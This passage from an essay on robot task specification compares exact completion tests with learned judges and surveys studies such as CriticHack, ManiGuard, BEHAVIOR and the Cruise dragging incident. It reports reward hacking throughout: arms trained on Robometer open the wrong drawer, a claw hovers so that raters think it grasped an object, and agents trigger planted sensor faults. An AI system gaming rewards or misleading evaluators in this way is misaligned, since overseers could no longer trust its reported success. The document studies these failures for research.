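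A robot can also exploit errors in its world model. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Doom entirely inside a world model and found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. This does not work in the real game. The system by Hansen and colleagues partly protects against such errors because it keeps trying its plans in the simulator and learning from the results. If a plan relies on a false prediction by the world model, it fails in the simulator, and the system uses the failure to correct the model. But if a plan relies on an error in the simulator itself, it succeeds, and the world model learns the error.

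The most direct remedy is to finish training on the real robot, where solids cannot overlap. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) started with controllers that succeeded more than 99% of the time on ten simulated tasks. On four of these tasks, for example, they succeeded in only 65% to 80% of real attempts. Guo and colleagues then trained a second controller on the real arm for half an hour per task. It uses images from two wrist cameras to correct each movement of the original controller. Success rose to between 95% and 100%, and they note that factories typically require at least 95%. The cameras also show things that the CAD models leave out, such as manufacturing defects.

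This method works only if the original controller sometimes succeeds, and it needs an automatic way to recognize success. Guo and colleagues reward the arm when its gripper is within 3 mm and 5 degrees of the correct final position. Because the rule measures the gripper rather than the part, it is reliable only if the gripper holds the part rigidly. If the part slips upward between the fingers, the gripper can reach its final position and the arm can earn the reward while the part is still outside the hole.

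## Exact completion tests compared with learned judges

Guo and colleagues could reward a real robot arm automatically because they knew exactly where its gripper should end up. A robot in a home rarely has such precise information. Its cameras can see a drawer, but no sensor measures how many millimeters the drawer is open. Engineers therefore increasingly use a learned judge, a trained model that scores a robot's performance from images and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer".

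The argument for complete specifications requires a test that passes exactly when the robot has done the task. If exact tests prevent misbehavior that learned judges allow, a robot trained with an exact test should misbehave less than the same robot trained with a learned judge.

### How a learned judge scores a robot

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge of the same name, a general model for images and text that was further trained on more than a million recordings, mostly of robots of 21 kinds. For a successful recording, the model learns to give a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1. A failed attempt may gain and lose progress several times, so the model also learns to pick the better of two recordings. Some of these pairs are artificial, made for example by playing part of a successful recording backward to show progress being undone.

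Such judges can be very useful. In one test, training a real arm with Robometer's scores raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene between attempts. With a rival judge, RoboReward, success reached 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. The paper that introduced that judge, *RoboReward* (2026), warns that even small reward errors can noticeably affect how much a robot improves.

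### One robot and two sources of reward

The closest available controlled comparison is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open and serves as a distractor. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

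The training runs in the main comparison differed only in their reward. Each began with the same controller, which had learned from demonstrations, and used the same optimizer and 5,040 practice attempts. Some runs used Robometer's estimate, from eight camera frames, of the probability that the arm had succeeded. Others used an exact completion test, which divided the middle drawer's final opening by 54 mm and capped the result at 1, so an opening of 27 mm earned 0.5.

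Luo and colleagues then tested each controller on the same 512 simulated attempts. The starting controller succeeded in 17.2% of them and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Source of reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
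| Exact completion test | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The 1.6-point rise under the exact test may be noise, since its margin of error is ±3.6 points. Robometer had a much clearer effect. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, and three further runs did the same.

The difference also appeared on a real arm and cabinet, where Luo and colleagues ran the controllers without further training. In 120 trials each, wrong-drawer failures occurred 8.3% of the time with the starting controller, 24.2% with the controllers trained on Robometer and 10.0% with those trained on the exact test. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. Luo and colleagues used the exact test as a reward only in simulation, so these trials do not show how well such a test would work as a reward on a physical robot.

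An engineer might easily have missed the problem. Before using a learned judge, people usually check that it separates successes from failures, and during training they check that success is rising. Robometer passed both checks. A randomly chosen success from the starting controller outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which the arm accomplished little, and these are easy to recognize. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. The starting controller's failures comprised 72 of the wrong-drawer kind and 352 others, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

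$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850$$

Robometer detected that the arm was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored below 0.02.

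### Successes that also open the upper drawer

An attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success, so the wrong-drawer failures exclude it, but the last column of the table includes it. Under the exact test, the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 9.6. Luo and colleagues later pooled eight runs with the exact test and found that success had risen by 14.5 points, of which attempts that opened both drawers accounted for 3.7.

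The exact test measured the middle drawer correctly but did not cover the other drawers. If the owner wants the upper drawer left alone, the specification fails the coverage premise, even though its test is accurate. This side effect of training on an exact test was measured in a scene with only three drawers and an arm.

The effect is modest and may depend on the situation. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different drawer layout and starting controller. In that setup, an exact test that rewarded opening the middle drawer further changed the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer by only 0.3 points, with a margin of 3.3.

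### Why wrong-drawer openings grow

Training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. The reason is that they mostly replaced attempts that scored much lower. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original behavior:

$$\text{new share}\;\propto\;\text{old share}\times e^{r/\beta}$$

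Here r is the reward for an attempt, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the controller to its original behavior. When β is large, behavior changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with, which in the drawer task are all the other attempts.

Suppose the arm makes 100 attempts, with outcomes and average Robometer scores close to those of the starting controller, and β is 0.5. In five (an invented number) of the 17 successful attempts, the arm also opens the upper drawer. For simplicity, the exact test is pass or fail.

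| Outcome | Attempts before | Robometer's score | Share after training on Robometer | Exact score | Share after training on the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only the middle drawer | 12 | 0.64 | 21% | 1 | 43% |
| Opens both drawers | 5 | 0.64 | 9% | 1 | 18% |
| Fails but opens the upper drawer | 14 | 0.61 | 23% | 0 | 7% |
| Fails in some other way | 69 | 0.18 | 48% | 0 | 33% |

Robometer's average score over the 100 attempts is 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures score above average, at 0.61, so their share grows along with that of the successes. Under the exact test, the average is 0.17 and wrong-drawer failures score 0, so their share shrinks. But attempts that open both drawers score 1, the same as attempts that open only the middle drawer, so their share grows by the same factor. As a result, the share of attempts that open the upper drawer rises from 19% to 24% even under the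 exact test.

The sizes of these changes depend on β and on the simplified scores. Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the individual scores of the 512 starting attempts. For training on Robometer, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. In eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. For the exact test, it predicted a slight fall in wrong-drawer failures, but they rose by 1.9 points, with a margin of error of 3.3. The formula doesn't account for new behavior created by training, because it can only reweight what the controller already does.

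Stronger optimization against a learned judge can reduce success. In another version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to a controller that didn't change. In one run, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and reduced successes from 12 to 4. Training on the exact reward gave 54 successes and one wrong-drawer failure. When optimization is this strong, the highest-scoring attempts dominate, and under Robometer many of those open the wrong drawer.

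The same reasoning predicts when a learned judge will do no harm. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a nearly identical decoy cube beside it. The starting controller chose a cube mainly by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target, and training would make whichever outcome scored higher more common. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from one position. With the decoy in that position, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, the share fell from 18% to zero. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training. An exact reward eliminated wrong-cube stacks in both arrangements.

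Someone who tried Robometer only with the target in the favored position would have had no reason to distrust it. Luo and colleagues recommend recording the starting controller's attempts, labeling those that act on the wrong object, and checking whether they score higher than the attempts they compete with. This check needs only the starting controller. It correctly predicted the direction in all nine studies where they applied it, although they made two of the predictions after training.

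### Removing the reward for moving other objects

Luo and colleagues also repaired Robometer's reward without retraining the model. After each simulated attempt, their software does the following:

1. It restores the simulator's record of the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer will see.
2. It puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its starting position, and leaves the arm and the middle drawer as they were.
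3. It draws the eight images again and has Robometer score them.

In the redrawn images of a wrong-drawer failure, the arm moves but the upper drawer stays where it began. The average score of these failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the exact test. On the real arm, the resulting controllers had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of trials. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help.

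The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points. The repair stops rewarding the arm for opening that drawer, but neither the repair nor the exact test penalizes it. Under either one, an arm that opens both drawers can score as well as one that opens only the middle drawer.

A more obvious remedy is to withhold the reward whenever any other object moves. Luo and colleagues tried this with a limit of 1 mm. The starting controller succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those it moved another drawer more than 1 mm, so nearly every success earned no reward. After training, successes fell to 25 of 512. The rule forbade too much, like the earlier attempt to deal with the frame problem by forbidding a robot to change anything outside its task. A looser limit would permit light contact, but someone would have to decide how much movement matters for each object.

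Another remedy was a small judge trained only for this task, on 384 attempts that the simulator had labeled as successes or failures. In the second drawer layout, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, so not all learned judges have Robometer's weakness. But both remedies work by giving a learned judge some of the information that an exact test uses. The labels came from exact measurements, and the redrawn images require the exact position of every object.

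### Safety rules checked alongside success

Other researchers have measured how often a robot passes an exact completion test while doing something unsafe. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 simulated household tasks, each with a success test and separate safety rules written in temporal logic. The rules cover mishaps such as spills, collisions and actions done in the wrong order. Software checks the rules against the simulator's state at every step but never intervenes, so a robot can complete a task while breaking a safety rule, or fail without breaking any.

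Across more than 23,000 runs, large pretrained robot models broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs, depending on the model. Two models with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke the rules. Some models looked safer than they were because they did little. Without extra training, these models obeyed the rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30% to 54% of the runs in which they engaged with the objects.

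Peng and colleagues then trained the models further on demonstrations that had passed the same safety checks. One model engaged with the objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. More demonstrations of the same kind did not close the remaining gap. Because these models learned from demonstrations, the results show how often a completion test misses unsafe conduct, but not whether rewarding models for passing the test makes such conduct more common.

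Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, applied reusable safety rules to seven robot models on 90 simulated tasks. One rule requires every object that the robot releases to come to rest:

$$\Box\,(\text{released} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{settled})$$

To compare models fairly, Huang and colleagues counted violations per opportunity, such as drops per released object, so that a model wouldn't look safer just because it never let go of anything. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times the violation rate of successful ones. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, however, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with about 0.06 for all runs. The researchers conclude that the robots reached the goal in these tasks through unsafe contact.

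Both projects used exact rules to find the harm that exact completion tests had missed. A specification can therefore cover side effects that its writers list, including ones that depend on the order of events. In the drawer task, a 20 mm limit on the upper drawer's movement would have caught every attempt in the last column of the results.

### The claw that only appeared to grasp

Dharna and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2017 in which a robot claw was supposed to learn to grasp an object. A program inferred the reward from the judgments of people who repeatedly watched two video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. They saw the scene from only one angle, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

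The claw misled people into thinking it had grasped an object when it was only hovering in front of it. The drawer arm's error was visible in Robometer's images, which showed the upper drawer opening instead of the middle one, but Robometer still scored it highly. The two failures need different repairs. Depth cues would not help Robometer identify the middle drawer, and putting other objects back in place would not reveal that the claw had failed to grasp its object.

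An exact test based on the object's height would have given the hovering claw no reward, because the object was still on the table. But exact tests can also count unfinished tasks as complete, as when the peg cell's test registers a fingertip under the laser as a seated peg.

### Exact tests outside the simulator

The exact test in the drawer experiment relied on a simulator that reports every object's position without error, and few real robots have such accurate information. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking a robot's work, including human judgment, formal rules, learned judges and signals from the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty. It finds that as checks become cheaper, faster and more frequent, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the robot has done the task.

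Exact tests of the final state are easy to run and repeat in a simulator. Wan and colleagues point out that cameras and other sensors on a real robot can only estimate an object's position, so researchers mostly use exact tests in simulation and learned judges for physical robots. Huang and colleagues describe the same limit for their safety rules. Outside a simulator, a robot would have to estimate contacts, positions and the identity of each object from noisy sensors, and someone would have to measure how often this noise made the checks wrong. Exact tests are easier in a factory, where a fixture can hold a part still while an instrument measures it.

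Wan and colleagues also say that a judge's occasional errors tend to average out when engineers use it to choose among finished recordings. But when a robot trains on the judge's scores, one small set of wrongly scored situations can spoil the result, because training moves the robot toward whatever scores highest. Their September 2026 survey found no shared benchmark for measuring how far robots can exploit learned judges. Luo and colleagues' experiments supply some of the missing measurements, but only for two simulated tasks and a few judges.

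One of the survey's proposals is to rescore the trained robot with a panel of judges that played no part in its training, and to calculate

$$\frac{\text{rise in the panel's score}}{\text{rise in the training judge's score}}$$

If the training judge's score rises by 0.12 and the panel's by 0.03, the panel's scores show a quarter of the gain. The proposal works only if the judges have different weaknesses. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61 and successes 0.64, while RoboReward gave both 0.95. If a robot trained on Robometer's scores had learned to open the wrong drawer, a panel consisting of RoboReward would probably have given it a high score.

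A robot can also exploit faults in the sensors that supply the numbers for an exact formula. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) simulates such faults. A four-legged robot received a false bonus when it hit the ground hard while moving forward, as if the impact had overloaded its motion sensor. Another running robot received one when its front end was low and its speed was high, as if the sensor that tracks the ground had failed. Standard learning programs learned to trigger the malfunctions at the expense of the intended task. The researchers planted these faults, so the experiments do not show how often real sensors fail in ways that a robot could exploit.

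Their remedy is to check an unexpected reward before the program learns from it. The program trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the values it has learned so far, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In all seven test environments, the program performed about as well as one trained on the true objective.

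The method needs some initial data in which the robot does not exploit the fault, and Opryshko and colleagues do not promise that it catches every exploit. In the peg cell, an engineer could record a few hundred ordinary insertions before letting the arm practice. If some of those recordings showed the arm putting a fingertip under the laser, the program would learn to assign value to that too.

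## Repair, household work and driving

In the peg cell, every peg and housing should match the same files. Other kinds of work give an engineer less to rely on.

| Work | What an engineer can write down beforehand | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | The parts, their positions and the order of steps | Small errors in position and shape |
| Repair | The part as designed | Wear, dirt, corrosion, missing pieces and earlier repairs |
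| Household work | The goal and the kinds of objects involved | Where things are, and what else the owner cares about |
| Driving | The road map and the traffic law | What other people are about to do |

### Rebuilding a worn blade

An impeller is a wheel of blades that drives gas or liquid through a machine. When the blades wear down, a workshop can rebuild them by melting new metal onto the old. *EBuddy* (2026) presents software that helps a worker and a robot arm scan a damaged impeller for such a repair. The whole job has five steps:

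1. The arm moves a 3D scanner over the impeller to record its present shape.
2. Software lines up the scan with the CAD model and calculates where the two differ.
3. The software plans where to add metal.
4. A machine deposits slightly more metal than is missing and mills off the excess.
5. The arm scans the impeller again, and the software checks the new shape against the tolerances.

The first scan may already have gaps. Some blades are less than 10 mm thick, with deep, narrow spaces between them that standard scanning motions do not capture well.

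The second step requires deciding which departures from the designed shape matter. The CAD model fully defines that shape but does not contain this decision. Suppose a blade designed to be 8 mm thick has lost 2 mm of height at its tip. The comparison shows the missing 2 mm, and the machine replaces them. But years of use have also bent the blade 0.5 mm to one side, so the comparison shows 0.5 mm of metal missing from one face and 0.5 mm too much on the other. A robot programmed to restore the designed shape would add metal to one undamaged face and mill it off the other. An engineer might prefer to leave the bend and rebuild the tip to follow it, or to scrap the impeller in case the bend has weakened it.

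Inspection also depends on which defects someone expects. *Closed-loop sweep planning for robotic 3D laser inspection* (2026) notes that comparing robotic scans with CAD models has become a standard way to inspect parts, but that most of a full scan contributes nothing to the final decision. Its planner starts with possible defects of various types, locations and sizes, and chooses the scanning path that should most quickly rule out those the part doesn't have. This saves time, but the laser cannot detect a crack inside the metal, whichever path it follows.

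### Taking apart used products

The condition of a part can cause trouble during disassembly. *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly of End-of-Life 18650 Lithium-ion Battery Packs* (2026) reports ten trials in which a two-armed robot took apart packs of 21 cells. The robot extracted every cell in eight trials, and 206 of the 210 cells overall. In one of the two remaining trials, the holder hid corner cells from the camera, and in the other, a cell slipped as the arm lifted it. Trials took six minutes on average, excluding the time to remove a bracket, which a person had to do by hand.

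Part of this success came from checking an assumption in the first stage, where the robot took an extra depth image and corrected its approach before gripping. Without the correction, that stage succeeded in seven of ten trials instead of all ten.

Success rates can also depend on which units the researchers count. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (2026) tested a system that removes screws and covers on 120 used units. The system finished 72 and failed on 20. The researchers excluded the other 28 because dirt or spider webs hid the screws, or the housing was too deformed or cracked to handle. They report a completion rate of 78.3% (72 of 92), above their target of 75%. The rate across all 120 units is 60%. The system assumes visible screws and a sound housing, so the higher figure applies only when somebody has already removed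 the units that don't meet these conditions.

Disassembly is much harder for general-purpose robot models. In *A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026), a robot had to pull out a named computer component and put it in the right sorting zone. With the components in a fixture, a model called π0.5 succeeded in 23.7% of 350 trials, and a second model never did. A version of π0.5 trained for components still attached to a motherboard succeeded in 5% of 100 trials.

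Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. *UNMAKE* (2026), which studies two-armed disassembly, calls this a cascade failure. For example, if one screw is still in place, the robot cannot lift the lid, even if it performs the lifting motion correctly. If a component is already missing, *UNMAKE* counts skipping it as sensible adaptation rather than as a failure, although a robot following a fixed list of steps would still reach for it.

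### What repair limits leave to people

Engineers can turn some judgments about damage into numbers. For example, a repair manual might allow cracks of up to 3 mm and require the workshop to scrap any part with a larger one. A robot that measures a crack at 2.9 mm, give or take 0.2 mm, cannot tell whether the crack is within the limit. The manual could require scrapping in all doubtful cases, although the workshop would then throw away some sound parts. But the manual may have no rule for a 2 mm crack next to a patch of corrosion, where each defect is acceptable alone but the combination might not be.

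People also take over when the robot cannot do the work. *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026) concentrates on unscrewing the top cover of a car battery, which accounts for 10 of the 12 steps in dismantling the battery. Reflective metal and plastic confuse the depth sensor, and the robot sometimes detects the same object twice. For the full job, the researchers plan to have people handle parts that the robot cannot manipulate and help it change tools. The results come from one type of battery, with no second attempts, so they may not apply to other designs.

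### A chore as a logical goal

A repair robot has a drawing of the original part, but a kitchen has no such reference, so someone has to define what counts as tidy. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) collects such definitions for 1,000 everyday activities in a simulator. Crowdworkers wrote each activity's starting conditions and goal in a logical language meant for people without technical training. The designers took the lists of relevant objects from 5,000 WikiHow articles.

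*BEHAVIOR* (2021), which introduced this language, explains that the language, unlike PDDL, describes only states of the world and not the robot's actions. The robot may reach the goal however it can.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, work through a kitchen task in which the robot has to put three appliances into a cabinet and close it. In simplified notation, the goal is

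$$\text{in}(\text{appliance}_1, \text{cabinet}) \land \text{in}(\text{appliance}_2, \text{cabinet}) \land \text{in}(\text{mixer}, \text{cabinet}) \land \text{closed}(\text{cabinet})$$

The benchmark checks these four conditions in the final state. The robot succeeds if all four hold. Otherwise, its Q-score is the fraction that hold. In Rasouli and colleagues' example, the robot drops the mixer on the way, puts all three appliances into the cabinet and fails to close the door, so its Q-score is 3/4. If it had closed the door, it would have received full marks even though the mixer was damaged.

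The goal leaves out much else that an owner would care about:

- whether the appliances stand upright
- whether the robot scratched the cabinet or knocked a chair over
- whether the dishes that were already in the cabinet are intact
- whether the owner can still reach the appliance used every morning

An author could add some of these as conditions on the final state, but "never drop the mixer" does not fit the format because it concerns the whole run. The simulator also treats most objects as rigid bodies, so a fall may leave no damage for a final check to find.

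Rasouli and colleagues therefore changed the score so that a condition counts only if the robot also handled the object safely and, where orientation matters, left it within 30 degrees of upright. The example then scores 2/4. They reran the two best models from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition based on the benchmark, on 20 tasks.

| Score | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen task, original | 0.275 | 0.200 |
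| Kitchen task, adjusted for safety | 0.175 | 0.050 |
| Average of 20 tasks, original | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| Average of 20 tasks, adjusted for safety | 0.239 | 0.173 |

The average falls only a little, but in 17 of the 20 tasks the winner mishandled objects it was supposed to move. Many of those mistakes also made the robot fail the original condition, so there was no credit left for the adjustment to remove. As robots improve, more of them will presumably finish the chore after dropping something, and the original score will then omit more of the damage.

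### The 2026 household challenge

Robots have improved quickly at these chores. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 tasks in seven simulated buildings, up from 50 tasks in three. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the team that finished second, lists the official results on the private test.

| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
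| 2026 first place, The North Star | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2026 second place, He and colleagues | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 third place, Cyber | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |

The 2026 robots also had less time, 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration instead of twice. Most of the remaining failures seem to come from unreliability. When He and colleagues picked the best result for each starting situation from all their past test runs, success rose to 79.5%. No single version of their system can match that, but it means some version had completed most of the chores from most of the starting situations.

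Unlisted assumptions caused some of the failures. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report entering a model built on the 2025 winner. Their score on the bacon-cooking task fell from 0.757 to zero. The bacon tray was at about the same height in the fridge in all 199 training demonstrations, but in seven of the ten test situations it was on a shelf about 41 cm lower. The goal did not mention shelves, and a person would have reached lower. The lower shelf can't fully explain the failure, though, because the model also scored zero in the other three situations.

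Larchenko and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, control the robot on 14 tasks that their own model did badly. Astra practiced each task beforehand, wrote itself notes, and then worked from camera images and the robot's joint positions. Its average Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for their own model. It struggled with pouring and precise placement, and it sometimes knocked objects out of place. It could also get stuck repeating itself when a task looked finished but was not. The simulation paused whenever Astra was thinking, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating. An episode typically took about 17 times as long as the activity it simulated.

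### Goals that pass without the chore

Rasouli et al. and Larchenko et al. both sorted failures into categories, none of which describes a robot that satisfied a goal in an unintended way. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because a robot that gamed its goal would have counted as a success.

The incentive was also small because these models learned mainly by copying people, but some entrants added a stronger one. He and colleagues describe how the 2025 runner-up repeatedly trained its model on its own successful runs, and they used some of those runs to train their own system. This kind of training reinforces any run that meets the goal, including one in which the mixer falls but still ends up in the cabinet.

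Loopholes are common in similar benchmarks. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the instructions for 142 simulated tasks with their completion tests, look for situations where the two should disagree, and build those situations in the simulator. A second model, which was given only the instruction, the images and the test's result, checked whether the task was really done. The researchers found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty let unfinished work pass, and 21 rejected work that met the instruction.

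One task asks the robot to place an object on a stand. The test requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the gripper to have received the command to open. In the staged run, the robot held a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and commanded its gripper to open. The robot passed the test at the next step of the simulation, before its fingers had released the mouse. The test would have worked for ordinary attempts, where the robot opens its gripper only after setting the object down.

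The tests in RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks, had 17 defects that let unfinished work pass and one that failed finished work. Song and colleagues corrected the tests and applied the old and new versions to the same runs by trained robot models. The verdicts differed in up to 9.1% of a model's runs. This shows that the defects affect real results, but it does not show that any robot had learned to exploit them. The audit did not include BEHAVIOR.

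Tests can also reject good work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot runs, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A robot trained on such a test would learn to satisfy the hidden condition instead of the request.

Like the exact test for the drawer, household success tests can miss side effects. In *RoboPRO* (2026), adding clutter lowered the success rates of three robot models by only 9 to 13 percentage points, but the rate of collisions with other objects rose from 0.03 to between 0.27 and 0.37. *SafeCasa* (2026) collects runs with a similar problem, such as one in which the gripper opens too early but the object happens to land in the right place.

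### Trials with real household robots

General-purpose robots have also worked outside simulation, though mostly on short jobs with researchers nearby. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) tested a robot on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storage, food preparation and tool use. It succeeded in 57.9% of trials, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. Both rates are far below the 95% that Guo and colleagues say factories typically require, even though each task was much shorter than most of BEHAVIOR's chores.

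Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, let a language model write and revise the control programs for real robots. After a mobile robot hit a cabinet while practicing, the model added a check that the robot has enough room before it turns its base. The instructions had not mentioned cabinets, and the model added the check without help. But it did so only after the collision, so the method is safer for mistakes that do little harm the first time.

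### A pull-over with a person beneath the car

Some mistakes are too harmful to serve as practice. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the accident as a side impact. The car then began to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

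Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop instead of continuing.

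These findings come from a review that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm in charge, Quinn Emanuel, also had General Motors as a client, and Koopman (2024) notes that the technical analysis was published with redactions. However, a federal document supports the main point. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise stated that the software could make a car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was, such as after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise also stated that with the new software, the car would have stayed still on October 2.

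Pulling over after a minor side impact is a sensible rule, because a stopped car in a traffic lane is a danger to others. A simplified specification might contain these two rules:

$$\Box\,(\text{side impact} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{at the roadside})$$

$$\Box\,(\text{person under the car} \rightarrow \text{stationary})$$

Both rules are exact and express what people want, but the software can apply them only to its own estimate of what happened. It had wrongly concluded that there was a side impact and had not located the woman, so the first rule required it to drive and the second did not apply. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the car satisfied the specification, S, but the domain assumption that its estimate matched the real collision was false. The pull-over was therefore not a case of gaming, and a more precise definition of "at the roadside" would not have prevented it.

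A specification can rely less on that estimate by reversing the default, so that after any collision the car stays still until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath. This would leave more cars stopped in traffic after harmless bumps, much as requiring a manual reset after every obstacle would have stopped the forklifts in the bottling plant more often. The right choice depends on how often the estimate is wrong and how much harm each error causes, and the traffic law does not include either number.

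### What formal traffic rules cover and assume

Researchers have translated parts of traffic law into temporal logic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes versions of German highway rules and of provisions from the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. These rules cover topics such as safe following distance and overtaking. The references in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) list a formalization of interstate rules from 2020 and one of intersection rules from 2022.

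The rule on following distance shows what such a translation involves. German law requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formal version that depends on the speed of the vehicle ahead and on how hard each of the two can brake. It assumes that the one ahead can brake harder. The ordinary equations for braking then give a required distance of

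$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

where v is the speed of the car behind, t its reaction time and b its braking deceleration, while v_o and b_o are the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead. Let both travel at 20 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the one ahead at 10 m/s², the distance is 10 + 25 − 20 = 15 meters.

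The last term subtracts the 20 meters that the vehicle ahead needs to stop. If that vehicle hits a parked truck and stops almost on the spot, there is almost nothing to subtract, and the required distance is 35 meters. A car following at 15 meters, as the formula allows, would hit it at about 18 meters per second. The formula accounts for sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, but not for a crash that stops it abruptly. It also does not apply to a woman thrown into the lane by another car, since she was not a vehicle ahead that braked.

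The law itself is less rigid, because it requires only that the distance "generally" be large enough. Whoever writes the formula has to drop that word or list the exceptions. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes a form of logic in which one rule can override another, so exceptions and conflicts have a defined result. Other methods rank the rules and relax the less important ones first. A car blocked by a broken-down van could then cross a solid line, as long as it does not endanger oncoming traffic.

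Ranking the rules would not have helped in San Francisco, because a car can put "do not move while a person is underneath" ahead of "clear the lane" only if it detects that a person is underneath.

### Whether the risk lies in the pieces or the joins

A defender of complete specifications might answer that open-ended work consists of smaller tasks, each easier to specify. Fetching a drink means going to the fridge, opening it, grasping a bottle and closing the door. An engineer can write down preconditions and effects for each step, as in PDDL. The robot then only has to chain steps it can already do.

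Some evidence supports this view. In work by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, a robot practiced jobs such as moving boxes and tucking in chairs separately, and stored each program with its preconditions and checks. It reused these programs on a longer tidying task and needed less intervention from the language model. Li and colleagues describe another system, in which a language model inspects records of each step, repairs the faulty step and saves working programs for later. These features raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%.

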